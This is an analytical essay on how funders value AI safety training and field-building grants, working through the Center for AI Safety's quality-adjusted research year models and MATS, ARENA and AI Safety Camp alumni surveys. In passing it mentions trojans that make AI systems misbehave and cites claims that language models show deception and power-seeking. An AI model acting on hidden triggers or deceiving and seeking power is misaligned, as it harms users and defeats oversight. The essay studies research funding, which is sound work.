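# Valuing AI safety training and field-building grants in counterfactual researcher-years

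## What these grants buy and how a researcher-year is counted

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025. Some of them entered the field because language models had made the subject famous, and others came through courses, fellowships and student groups that philanthropists funded.

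A talent-pipeline grant funds a programme that recruits, trains or places people in AI safety work, whereas a research grant funds the research itself. A funder choosing between the two, or between one fellowship and another, wants to know how much research each grant adds. The funder can estimate the years of research that would not have happened without the grant, adjust them for quality and timing, and divide by the cost.

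### The programmes

Student groups reach people before they start their careers. Members read about AI safety together, go on retreats with working researchers and encourage each other to apply for opportunities. Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024, runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which funds and mentors the students who run these groups. Kairos (2026) reports that the fellowship has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

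Introductory courses serve students and established professionals from other fields who are curious about AI safety but know little about it. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now says it has trained over 10,000 people, mostly through free online courses. Bootcamps are the next step for people who want technical skills. ARENA taught machine learning for safety work to 26 participants in London between 25 May and 26 June 2026. ML4Good (2026) runs shorter camps of about nine days and 20 people, and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as a BlueDot course.

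Mentored fellowships pair people who are nearly ready to do research with working researchers. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs for about three months at a time. It currently pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers their housing, meals and travel, and gives those in technical subjects a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. Fellows can apply for a further six to twelve months of support.

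Career grants go directly to individuals of any age. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), offers them for graduate study, unpaid internships or a few months of independent study. One recipient described in its *Career development and transition funding* is Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft who took a BlueDot Impact course. She used the grant to leave her job for a master's degree in machine learning, and later joined the UK AI Security Institute. BlueDot now gives its own transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000.

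Many people pass through several of these programmes. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood Research on the group's retreat, did the MATS fellowship at Redwood and then took a job there. The organisers of the student group, the retreat and the fellowship could each list him as a success.

### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team makes this kind of grant. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by team member Asya Bergal, reports that the team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team spent a similar amount on research that year, $157 million, according to the funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The $150 million covers conferences, shared offices, career advice and videos as well as training.

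The available totals for 2026 combine funding for talent with funding for research. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants will rise from about $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion, and those of the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy from $60 million to $350 million, though it notes that many of the figures are best guesses. Individual grants are clearer evidence that talent funding is growing too. Kairos, which had three staff in January 2026, has received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million in total.

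Most grants are far smaller. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice of the capacity-building team's programme, puts the average at around $300,000. At the bottom of the range, grants from EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* typically run from $10,000 to $150,000. This fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, now closed, which for years made small grants to individuals. Any method of valuing talent grants therefore has to work both for grants that cover one person's living costs and for grants that fund a whole organisation.

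### Why funders count careers

These grants are meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody can observe whether a summer fellowship has done so. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, commented on Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that most of the benefit lies in reduced existential risk, which cannot be observed directly in the near term, and that nearer-term measures may badly mislead. Careers are much easier to observe. Thomas-Walters notes that LinkedIn and conference proceedings show whether someone works at a safety organisation and whether they have published.

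The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, chose an intermediate unit for much the same reason. An estimate of risk reduction would let a funder compare a fellowship with anything else, but it would need strong assumptions about how research reduces risk. Funders can at least use data to guess how many researchers a programme affects and what those researchers will work on, and they can check those guesses within a few years. The Center's unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is measured against a year of work by an average research scientist today.

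Counting in researcher-years gives no value to people who do not do research. The Center for AI Safety says its framework ignores the labour of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, for example. Staff at Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage had become generalists, people who can start and run projects. Yet 80,000 Hours reports an estimate from Kairos and the research centre Constellation that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others will train in 2026. If Kairos is right about the shortage, a funder who ranks programmes by researcher-years alone will keep paying to train researchers when the field has a greater need for generalists.

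### What "counterfactual" means

A counterfactual researcher-year is a year of AI safety research that would not have happened if the funder had declined the grant.

Bryce Cai's career shows why the comparison matters. Cai had co-founded a start-up that made computational biology tools. In 2023, after a period of ill health, he decided to move into AI safety, and a grant from Coefficient Giving covered his living expenses during the transition. He had planned to work through introductory research projects, but the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered him an internship, during which he built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins with specialist software. SecureBio then hired him full time.

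Cai estimates that without the grant he would have moved into the field several months later. If the delay would have been four months and he works in the field for ten years, the grant added a third of a year, one-thirtieth of what it would be credited with if we counted placements. This gain is called acceleration, the time by which a programme brings forward the entry of someone who would have joined anyway.

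Other people report larger effects. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research, the AI evaluation organisation he runs, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He was already doing safety research on a grant before he joined MATS, so he credits the fellowship with the organisation's existence rather than with his own entry into the field.

Both men are guessing what they would have done without the grants, and funders chose their stories to publish. Coefficient Giving tries to consider this alternative before it awards a grant, and may turn down promising applicants who can get equivalent support elsewhere. That rule avoids the clearest cases of wasted money, but it cannot show what successful applicants would have done if refused. Some would have saved up, borrowed or studied in the evenings.

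### The basic calculation

The Center for AI Safety defines the benefit of a programme as the expected research with it minus the expected research without it, and divides by cost:

value per dollar = (R₁ − R₀) / C

Here R₁ is the expected number of quality-adjusted research years if the grant goes ahead, R₀ the expected number if it does not, and C the cost. When the effect of a grant is to bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out, the difference on top becomes a product:

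value per dollar = (N × T × Q) / C

N is the number of additional researchers, T is the average number of years each works in the field, and Q is a quality weight for how much a researcher's year counts relative to the standard year. N equals the number of participants multiplied by the conversion rate, which is the share who entered AI safety research because of the programme.

Take an invented fellowship with round numbers:

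- Participants: 50
- Additional researchers, at a conversion rate of 10%: 5
- Researcher-years, at 6 years each: 30
- Quality-adjusted years, at a weight of 0.5: 15
- Cost of $1.5 million: 10 quality-adjusted years per $1 million, or $100,000 per year

Because the inputs are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor. If 40 of the 50 alumni now worked in AI safety, the placement rate would be 80%, but that rate counts alumni in the field whether or not the program brought them there. An analyst who used it as the conversion rate would report 80 quality-adjusted years per $1 million, eight times the correct figure.

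The short formula can also undercount because it leaves out acceleration. Of those 40 alumni, 35 would have joined the field anyway. If 30 of them started four months sooner because of the fellowship, and none of them leaves the field earlier as a result, they add 10 researcher-years, or 5 after the quality weight. The total rises from 15 to 20, and the cost per researcher-year falls to $75,000.

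80,000 Hours makes a simpler estimate for BlueDot. Nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people the organisation had reached now hold full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, the effect equals nearly 100 careers. Unlike the count of 1,000, the 10% is an assumption, which 80,000 Hours presents as cautious. The result is proportional to it, so at 2% BlueDot would have added about 20 careers. The estimate also doesn't convert careers into years or include any costs.

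### The multiplier argument

The usual case for expecting these grants to achieve more than paying researchers directly is the multiplier argument. In Bergal's version, a person can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. Bringing in the friend nearly doubles what the first person achieves over a lifetime.

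The argument depends on other people being persuadable and about as able as the person who persuades them. Suppose a year of recruiting brings in p extra people on average, each of whom works T years at a fraction q of the recruiter's own ability. That year is worth more than a year of the recruiter's own research when p × T × q is greater than 1. If careers last six years and recruits are as able as the recruiter, the recruiter breaks even by bringing in one extra person every six years. The break-even rate rises to one every three years if recruits are half as able, and to five every three years if they are a tenth as able.

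There is a fair amount of evidence on persuasion, most of it from people's own accounts. When Coefficient Giving surveyed people in or near the field in 2023, 60% named a programme the team was funding among their four main influences, though Bergal cautions that field-building organisations had supplied some of the respondents. Newcomers also seem to become useful faster than before. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. Speed matters because rapid AI progress may shorten the period in which a new researcher can help. One reader of Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. If so, both T and q are lower for them than past careers would suggest.

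Equal ability is harder to establish. 80,000 Hours argues that talent in the field is heavy-tailed, with the best people producing far more than their peers, so a programme's value may depend on a handful of participants whom nobody can identify in advance. The argument also weakens as the recruiter's own work gets better. Bergal believes that many recent hires at large AI safety organisations could found or help to lead a capacity-building organisation and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he did not know how many had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the field does too little capacity-building, and said researchers should spend more of their time on it because research and recruitment help each other. A working researcher who mentors a newcomer is doing both, so the choice between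 them is less stark than it is in the algebra.

The argument's main advocates have a stake in it because Bergal's team makes these grants and 80,000 Hours receives some of them. That is a reason to want numbers from sources outside the programmes and their funder.

### Attempts to put numbers on it

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran its first survey of career influences in 2020 and its second, with 329 respondents, in 2023. Also in 2023, the Center for AI Safety released cost-effectiveness models of programmes for students and for professionals, along with their code. In January 2024, Arb Research published *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the organisers of the camp, which puts newcomers into mentored project teams for a few weeks. Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. In 2026, Thomas-Walters, an evaluation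 specialist new to the field, audited 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part.

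## The quality-adjusted research year: a full model step by step

The Center for AI Safety's models of July 2023 are the most explicit published attempt to estimate how much research a talent-pipeline grant produces. The Center commissioned them to help it choose between field-building programmes, and presented the results as a starting point for discussion. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers programmes for school pupils and university students. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers conference events for people who already work in machine learning. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) and show enough working for readers to see which assumption produces which number.

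### What counts as one QARY

One QARY is a year of research that meets seven conditions:

- The year contains 2,000 hours of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks).
- A research scientist does the work.
- The scientist has average ability for the machine learning research community.
- The topic matters as much to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to build AI systems that withstand inputs designed to fool them.
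- The scientist is at the most productive point of a career.
- The work happens now.
- The scientist stays in AI.

Work that differs from any of these conditions counts for more or less than a full QARY. The Center sets each weight by asking how many hours of the standard work it would trade for an hour of the other kind. In the model, a professor's hour is worth ten of a scientist's hours, and an engineer's or PhD student's hour is worth a tenth of a scientist's hour. If everything else is standard, a professor produces a QARY in five weeks and a PhD student in ten years.

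The weights for topics vary even more. Research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave, has a weight of 10. Research on making systems averse to seeking power has a weight of 100, and topics the Center considers barely relevant to safety have a weight of 0. Because the model multiplies the weights, a year from an average professor who studies trojans comes to 100 QARYs, a thousand times as much as a year from a PhD student who studies adversarial robustness. The weights are the Center's own judgements, and it accepts that other organisations may disagree.

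### From one year to a whole career

To value a participant, the modellers add up the weighted research over the 60 years after the programme begins:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

Two factors stay fixed throughout a career: s is scientist-equivalence, the weight for the person's role, and a is ability relative to the average machine learning researcher. The other five can change with t, the number of years since the start:

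- h(t) is research time, as a share of a full working year.
- r(t) is the relevance of the topic.
- p(t) is productivity, as a share of the person's peak.
- d(t) is the value of research at that date relative to research today.
- k(t) is the probability that the person still works in AI.

The benefit of a programme is the difference between this integral with the programme and without it, multiplied by the number of participants.

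The student paper starts with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so s is 0.02. They start research in year 2 and retire in year 60, after 58 years of work. With the programme they study adversarial robustness, so r is 1, and without it they study something irrelevant to safety, so r is 0. All other factors equal 1.

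- Each participant with the programme: 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs
- Each participant without it: 0
- Ten participants: 11.6 QARYs
- Cost-effectiveness: 11.6 / 0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million

The chance of a research career is 2% in both cases, so the programme adds no one to the research workforce. Its score of 58 per $1 million comes entirely from a change of topic.

### The undergraduate stipends, stage by stage

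The modellers then replaced the invented inputs with estimates for four student programmes. The Atlas Fellowship gave high-school students a scholarship and a ten-day course on rationality with some AI safety content. ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was the Center's own summer course for undergraduates, which it had already discontinued. The third programme was a student group, modelled as a composite of well-funded groups at top universities. The fourth gave stipends to undergraduates who had a research opportunity in machine learning safety.

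Cost-effectiveness in QARYs per $1 million changed as follows:

| After adding | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs and participant numbers | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Career odds and weights for roles | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and timing | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

At the first stage, each participant is still worth 1.16 QARYs, so the two programmes differ only in cost per student. The stipend programme's $50,000 budget and benefit of 28 QARYs imply about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each, compared with $20,000 each in the invented programme. This roughly tenfold lower cost raises the estimate from 58 to 560 QARYs per $1 million.

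Next, the modellers replaced the flat 2% with a sequence of hurdles. A student has to pursue technical safety work seriously, perhaps through an internship, then may or may not get into a leading PhD programme, and finally needs a job at a strong research institution. The model weights each possible job by role. Someone who has just finished a PhD counts as about 0.67 of a scientist on average, and the weight of 10 for professors can account for most of that. For example, a 5% chance of a professorship, a 16% chance of a scientist's job and a 10% chance of an engineer's would add up to 0.67, with three-quarters of it coming from the professorship. For the stipends, this stage raises the gain from 0.02 to about 0.09 of a scientist per student, and the estimate from 560 to 2,600.

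The third stage multiplies the result by seven, to 18,000. Stipend students have about average ability, so nearly all the increase comes from their research topics. The modellers expected the stipends to lead students to research that the Center rates well above adversarial robustness, although some would move to less relevant work after a PhD.

The last stage cuts the estimate about fiftyfold, to 340, because young researchers have yet to reach their peak, some will leave AI, and in the model each year of delay makes research 20% less valuable. This discount alone reduces the 58 years of work in the simple example to the equivalent of 2.9 years today, a twentyfold cut. The Atlas estimate falls about seventyfold because its participants are still at school, while the student group's falls only twentyfold because some of its members are PhD students who will start research soon.

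After all four stages the stipends are worth 17 QARYs in total, or about 0.7 for each student.

### The results

The Center compared its programmes with two hypothetical grants that pay researchers directly, one supporting a scientist for a year and the other a PhD student for five years.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
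| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| *Funded scientist* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Funded PhD student* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Atlas comes last mainly because of its cost. The first-stage figures imply about 110 participants at about $80,000 each. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers leaned towards optimistic guesses, but it still scored lowest. The model gives Atlas no credit for its aims beyond technical safety research. MLSS scores lower because the modellers thought it would do little to change what its students later studied.

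The three highest scores belong to events at NeurIPS or a similar machine learning conference. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition, and the workshop combined talks with awards for papers. The highest score is about 6,000 times the lowest. The modellers treated costs and attendance as uncertain, but the published figures are averages without ranges.

### Why a $5,200 social ranks first

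The social was a gathering for people at the conference who were interested in machine learning safety. Organisers counted as an attendee anyone who, by their rough estimate, had stayed for more than five minutes. One reader of the professional paper ran the code and reported several intermediate values, from which the headline number can be rebuilt:

- About 310 people attend, at roughly $15 each.
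- Many are professors, who count ten times, so the 310 attendees equal about 680 scientists.
- The average relevance of their research rises from 0.206 to 0.257, a gain of about 0.05.
- The gain lasts for the rest of their careers: 680 × 0.05 × 60 years gives roughly 2,100 QARYs.
- Lower productivity, departures from AI and the discount for timing cut this by a factor of 14, to 150.

Topic weights run so high that an average gain of 0.05 could come from just one attendee in 2,000 moving from an irrelevant topic to one rated 100. With 310 attendees, the whole estimate amounts to about a one-in-six chance that a single typical attendee makes that move and sticks to it.

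That could easily be true, since people do find collaborators at conferences, but it would be very hard to check. If the organisers surveyed every attendee a year later, they would most likely find nobody who had switched, and that result would be about as consistent with the model's assumption as with the social having no effect.

The reader was surprised that a social could produce half a QARY per attendee, and asked where the gain came from. The modellers replied that they had asked people with experience of the events which topics participants would pursue with and without the events, and had combined the answers with the Center's weights. The reader had also noticed that the code divided the total gain among 400 attendees, when expected attendance was about 312. Correcting that would raise the estimate by about a quarter, but this matters little because the total gain is itself a guess.

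A rate per million dollars is also misleading because a funder would have to run about 190 socials to spend that much, and the later ones would attract fewer new people. The modellers made the same point and concluded that a funder with a large budget should run several kinds of programme at once.

The workshop is an example of how quickly returns can fall. The Center also modelled a version with $75,000 less in awards, which cost $35,000 and produced 250 QARYs. The full version produces 360, so the last $75,000 adds only 110, or about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million. That is less than half the workshop's average of 3,300. A funder deciding whether to expand a programme needs to know the value of the last dollar, but the main table gives only the average.

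### The two baselines

The comparison grants confused readers of the student paper, one of whom could not see how paying a single scientist for a year could produce 84 years of research. Another reader worked out most of the answer, and the modellers confirmed it. They had assumed that the grant moves the scientist from a topic worth 0 to trojans research, worth 10, and that the scientist is ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher. Multiplying 10 by 10 gives 100 QARYs. Timing within the year and productivity slightly below the peak reduce this to 84.

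The modellers' calculation for the PhD student was rougher. They multiplied the same starting 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for a student's weight relative to a scientist, 5 for the number of years, and 0.5 for timing, to get 12.5. They said more exact inputs lower this to 8.4, close to the published 8.7. They defended the tenfold gap by noting that few PhD graduates become scientists and that scientists have many more citations.

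The discussion ends with a question from a commenter who looked for the assumption of tenfold ability in the code and found every ability setting equal to 1.

The assumption matters because it applies only to the baselines. Participants in the student programmes are assigned roughly average ability, except for the PhD students among them, who are set at 1.5, and those in the professional programmes are assigned exactly average ability. The modellers also wrote that they would hesitate to predict very large differences in ability before seeing a researcher's publications, which is hard to reconcile with a baseline in which the grant reliably goes to someone ten times better than average. If the scientist has average ability, the first baseline falls from 170 to 17 per $1 million, slightly below MLSS.

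Another assumption has the opposite effect. The model counts the funded scientist's work on trojans only while the grant lasts, but treats the slight change in interests among people who attend a social as lasting for decades. If the scientist stayed with the topic for a career, the baseline would rise about fivefold, to roughly 850. The stipends, at 340, could be twenty times as cost-effective as paying a scientist or less than half as cost-effective, depending on which of these two assumptions a funder changes. The published comparison is therefore weak evidence for funding students rather than research.

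### How much a later year counts

The research discount rate is the percentage by which research loses value for each year it is delayed. The modellers chose 20% because research fields tend to grow exponentially at first, which gives early work more influence and less competition. They suggested that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. They also considered 30% plausible, and said the rate would be higher if advanced AI were closer.

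An undergraduate halfway through a degree might finish a PhD in about eight years. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, a year of research then is worth 0.8⁸, or 0.17, of a year now, so it takes about six such years to equal one year today. Some people instead think the most useful safety work will need more advanced AI systems and better concepts than exist yet. Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year would value that same future year at 1.2⁸, or 4.3, years now. These two estimates of the value of the graduate's first year of research differ by a factor of about 26.

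The modellers expected current work to carry over to future AI systems. They argued that existing language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks and evaluations remain useful even if system designs change.

A constant discount of 20% also limits even an endless career that starts today to five years of present work, before any weights for role, ability or topic, because the series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on never exceeds 5. In a discussion of AI Safety Camp, Arb Research's evaluator initially assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten QARYs, or 333 QARYs per $1 million. After a commenter pointed out the limit, the evaluator cut the ten QARYs to 4.5, allowed for half of the newcomers becoming engineers, and arrived at about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year wait before the newcomers started work would roughly halve that again.

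Among the student programmes, the discount rate affects the totals much more than the ranking. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high rates, because its PhD students start soon, and ties for last at very low ones. The ranking of student programmes against professional ones is more sensitive to the rate. High rates favour events for professionals because they affect research immediately, while the undergraduate stipends rank first at very low rates.

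Part of the argument for 20% has weakened since 2023, because the field has grown and a newcomer is now less likely to be one of the first three people in a neglected subfield. The case for a high rate now depends more on how little time may remain for human research to help. If that time ends on a particular date, a smooth discount describes it badly. In the model, research done ten years from now keeps a tenth of its value, but someone who expects AI systems to have taken over the work by then would value it at zero.

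### How far the inputs can move the results

Relevance has the widest range of reasonable values of any input. According to the modellers, switching between two plausible views of it could change a programme's final benefit by a factor of 1,000. A programme that gives each student a 10% chance of moving to a topic rated 100 has the same value as one that gives each a 1% chance of moving to a topic rated 1,000. Nobody has settled which topics deserve which rating.

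The Trojan Detection Challenge shows how small the assumed effects are. The modellers guessed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were already spending half their research on trojans, a topic rated 10, and half on topics rated 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They then assumed that 2% of this research would shift towards trojans after the competition, raising the average to 5.15. The Center also modelled a hypothetical prize with the same structure, but with $15,000 less in awards and a topic rated 100. It estimated a benefit of 490 QARYs for this prize, compared with 26 for the real competition.

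The modellers tested less contentious inputs separately. For the student programmes, they changed job prospects by about a third, and both non-labour fixed costs and the gap in weight between scientists and other roles by a factor of three. They also varied wages and organisers' hours. Only the change in role weights, applied to the student group, moved a result by a factor of three or more. The modellers called the results surprisingly stable on a logarithmic scale. This is a loose standard for choosing between programmes, because the stipends score only 2.4 times as high as the student group and twice as high as the funded scientist. The social's result was less stable than those of the other events, because a rise in labour costs could use up its small budget before it paid for any attendees.

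If the Center has overrated every topic by the same factor, correcting the error lowers all the scores by that factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors that affect only some programmes are more serious because they can change the ranking. The modellers told a sceptical reader that relative results depended little on how many people changed topic. The assumed shift differed only about twofold between the professional programmes, while cost per participant differed about twentyfold and the average weight for role about sevenfold. The reader answered that the small difference in shifts was itself an assumption. If workshops led a hundred times as many people to change topic as socials did, the ranking would change.

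The reader's argument is stronger. A workshop that asks researchers to write and submit papers could plausibly influence each person far more than a few minutes at a social. Because the modellers assumed similar effects, their ranking mostly reflects how cheaply each event attracts people and how many of them are professors.

They said most of the inputs were guesses, "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", which staff then adjusted for consistency and for differences between their own beliefs and those of outside practitioners. For the professional programmes, they called their approach to relevance "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. The Center also had an interest in the results, since the events and MLSS were its own programmes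 and it supplied the topic ratings. Still, it published a poor score for MLSS.

### Since 2023

The Center does not appear to have updated or replaced the models. The Center for AI Safety's code repository, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, lists only three recorded changes and no releases. A reader of the student paper asked whether the results had changed the Center's choice of programmes, but its later activities are only weak evidence on this question. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported socials at two major conferences for an estimated 200 or more researchers, a NeurIPS workshop that accepted 34 papers, a $250,000 prize competition for safety benchmarks and an online course with 240 participants. That mix fits the 2023 ranking, but the Center was running such events before the models existed, and the review gives no QARY estimates.

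More recent calculations may exist in private. In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal investigations of his programme's impact but never released them. Another commenter wished the funder would publish its estimates for grants above $10 million. Outsiders would struggle to make their own estimates, because only one of the 17 programmes in that audit publishes what it spends per outcome with staff time and overheads included.

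## From alumni figures to additional researchers

Programmes can find out where their alumni work, but they cannot directly observe N, the number of additional researchers in the basic calculation. Most of their headline figures are therefore placement rates. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 fellowship, it said that it had supported 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Multiplying the two gives about 357 people. This figure is unreliable even as a count of placements, because another MATS call for applicants gives the 80% only for alumni who graduated before 2025, which leaves out the fellows who have had the least time to find a job. Using 357 as an estimate of N would also assume that none of these people would have entered the field without the fellowship.

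### Who counts as working in AI safety

MATS published a fuller account of its alumni's careers in October 2024. Earlier that year it had surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (a response rate of 46%), 78% described their current work as research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) or on control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned).

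That 78% is made up of the 49% who had a job or internship and the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can mean a year of funded work on a promising idea or a few months between job applications. One alumnus had been applying for AI safety positions for years, found short-term grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that working in the field would make a difference. A funder who counts only jobs and internships would put the placement rate at 49%.

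The placement rate also depends on whether part-time work counts. MATS followed up 36 scholars who had stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. Within five months of the programme, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, so the placement rate is 61% if only the first group counts and 83% if both do.

### Alumni who did not reply

More than half of the alumni in the 2024 survey did not answer it. We can work out how much they could change the result by supposing first that none of them works in the field, and then that all of them do. If r is the response rate and s is the share of respondents who work in the field:

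lowest possible placement rate = r × s

highest possible placement rate = r × s + (1 − r)

For the MATS survey, the lowest possible rate is 0.46 × 0.78, or 36%. Adding the 54% who did not reply gives a highest possible rate of 90%. The gap between the two equals the share who did not reply, whatever the respondents said. A programme therefore needs replies from 90% of its alumni to narrow the range to ten percentage points by this method.

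Both extremes are unlikely. If the alumni who did not reply were half as likely as the others to work in the field, the overall rate would be 57%. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, although busy researchers also ignore surveys. In a correction to its analysis, MATS noted that three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful, and that two of them replied only in September 2024, too late to be included in its statistics. Late replies can be a rough guide to what non-respondents would have said, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

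The problem is worse in surveys with fewer replies. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (2024), Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 replied. Seventeen of those who replied worked on AI safety or had a side project in it.

MATS said in 2026 that it was preparing a new impact analysis. Its most recent alumni figures come from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents. MATS warns that respondents were self-selected, that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and that the results are best read as an upper bound. It gives no response rate, but a rough check is possible for the spring 2024 extension, which had 36 scholars and only four listed respondents. All four worked at an AI safety organisation, whereas 61% of the full group had been working full time on AI safety soon after the programme.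 Some of the remaining 39% may have found AI safety jobs since, but four replies are too few to estimate how many.

| Group | Replies | Working in the field, among those who replied | If no one else does | If everyone else does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension, surveyed in 2025 | 4 of 36 | 100% | 11% | 100% |
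| AI Safety Camp, all camps | 24 of 249 | 71% | 7% | 97% |
| ARENA, 2026 | 26 of 26 | 23% | 23% | 23% |

The 2025 survey also shows how unstable the categories can be. MATS broke down the answers of 106 respondents by cohort. Its cohort percentages imply that about 101 of them worked at an AI safety organisation and about 86 at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI systems), so at least 81 must be in both groups. Yet MATS's own summary of the survey gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, while the cohort figures imply 95%. Until MATS reconciles the two, the survey is poor evidence for any particular placement rate.

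ML4Good's 2026 assessment reports a response rate and accounts for missing alumni by extrapolating from those who replied. This gives a single figure instead of the range that the bounds give, but it requires an assumption about how the two groups differ. A programme can avoid that assumption by looking up the missing alumni, most of whom have a public profile.

### What MATS asked about the alternative

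Even complete career data would not show what alumni would have done without the programme. In 2024, MATS asked alumni about this counterfactual for their publications. It found that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the fellowship, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. It also reported that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

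This 78% is separate from the 78% who worked on alignment. It presumably covers only the people who had published, since otherwise more people would have credited MATS with a publication than had one. If so, about 49 respondents had published, and about 38 of them thought the publication possibly or probably depended on MATS. Those 38 are about 24% of all alumni from the four programmes.

MATS did not report how many chose each word. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the work would not have appeared and "probably" means 75%. We would then expect about 10 of the 49 to owe their publication to MATS if all 38 chose "possibly", and about 29 if all 38 chose "probably". Reporting a separate total for each word would have removed most of this threefold range without collecting more data.

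Even an accurate count of publications would not measure how many researchers a program added. Someone who spends a summer on a mentor's project would not have written that paper elsewhere, but might have written a different one. The job questions have a similar weakness. MATS asked alumni who had passed the first round of interviews for a job whether the fellowship had contributed to their progress. Only 8% said it had not, but a fellowship can contribute to an application that would have succeeded anyway.

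Other answers suggest that MATS accelerated alumni's work. 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publications forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The respondent who reported founding the research organisation Timaeus thought that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year.

Three in ten alumni said they would have come to MATS without any stipend, at a time when it was paying $4,800 a month. This shows strong motivation, which is some evidence for a low conversion rate, because such people may well have found another way into the field. But they may also have been willing to come unpaid because they had no comparable way to get a mentor, so their answer doesn't show what they could have done without the program.

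In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, MATS attributed a large part of its impact to accelerating researchers who might still have entered AI safety but would have taken much longer to become competent. At the time, it accepted about 15% of applicants and strongly recommended that they complete an introductory course first. MATS thought the right comparison was with junior researchers who apply for funding, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. If MATS is right, a funder who judged it by its conversion rate alone would miss much of its impact. To value the acceleration, the funder would need to know how many months each fellow gained, but MATS asked about that only for publications and a few other outcomes.

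### Complete replies from a bootcamp

ARENA surveyed all 26 people who completed its 2026 bootcamp, so non-response cannot distort its results. On the last day, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months, a placement rate of 23%. All six had received their offers before the bootcamp began, so the bootcamp cannot have led to those offers, though it may have made the participants better at their jobs.

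Another six were in the middle of applying for a job. In two cases the process had started because the participant was working in the shared London office that hosts the bootcamp. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person had yet been hired. If both get jobs and neither would otherwise have entered the field, the conversion rate would be 8%. The survey took place on the last day, which is too early to establish the final rate. It could be higher, because eight more participants were applying for jobs and five planned to do so later.

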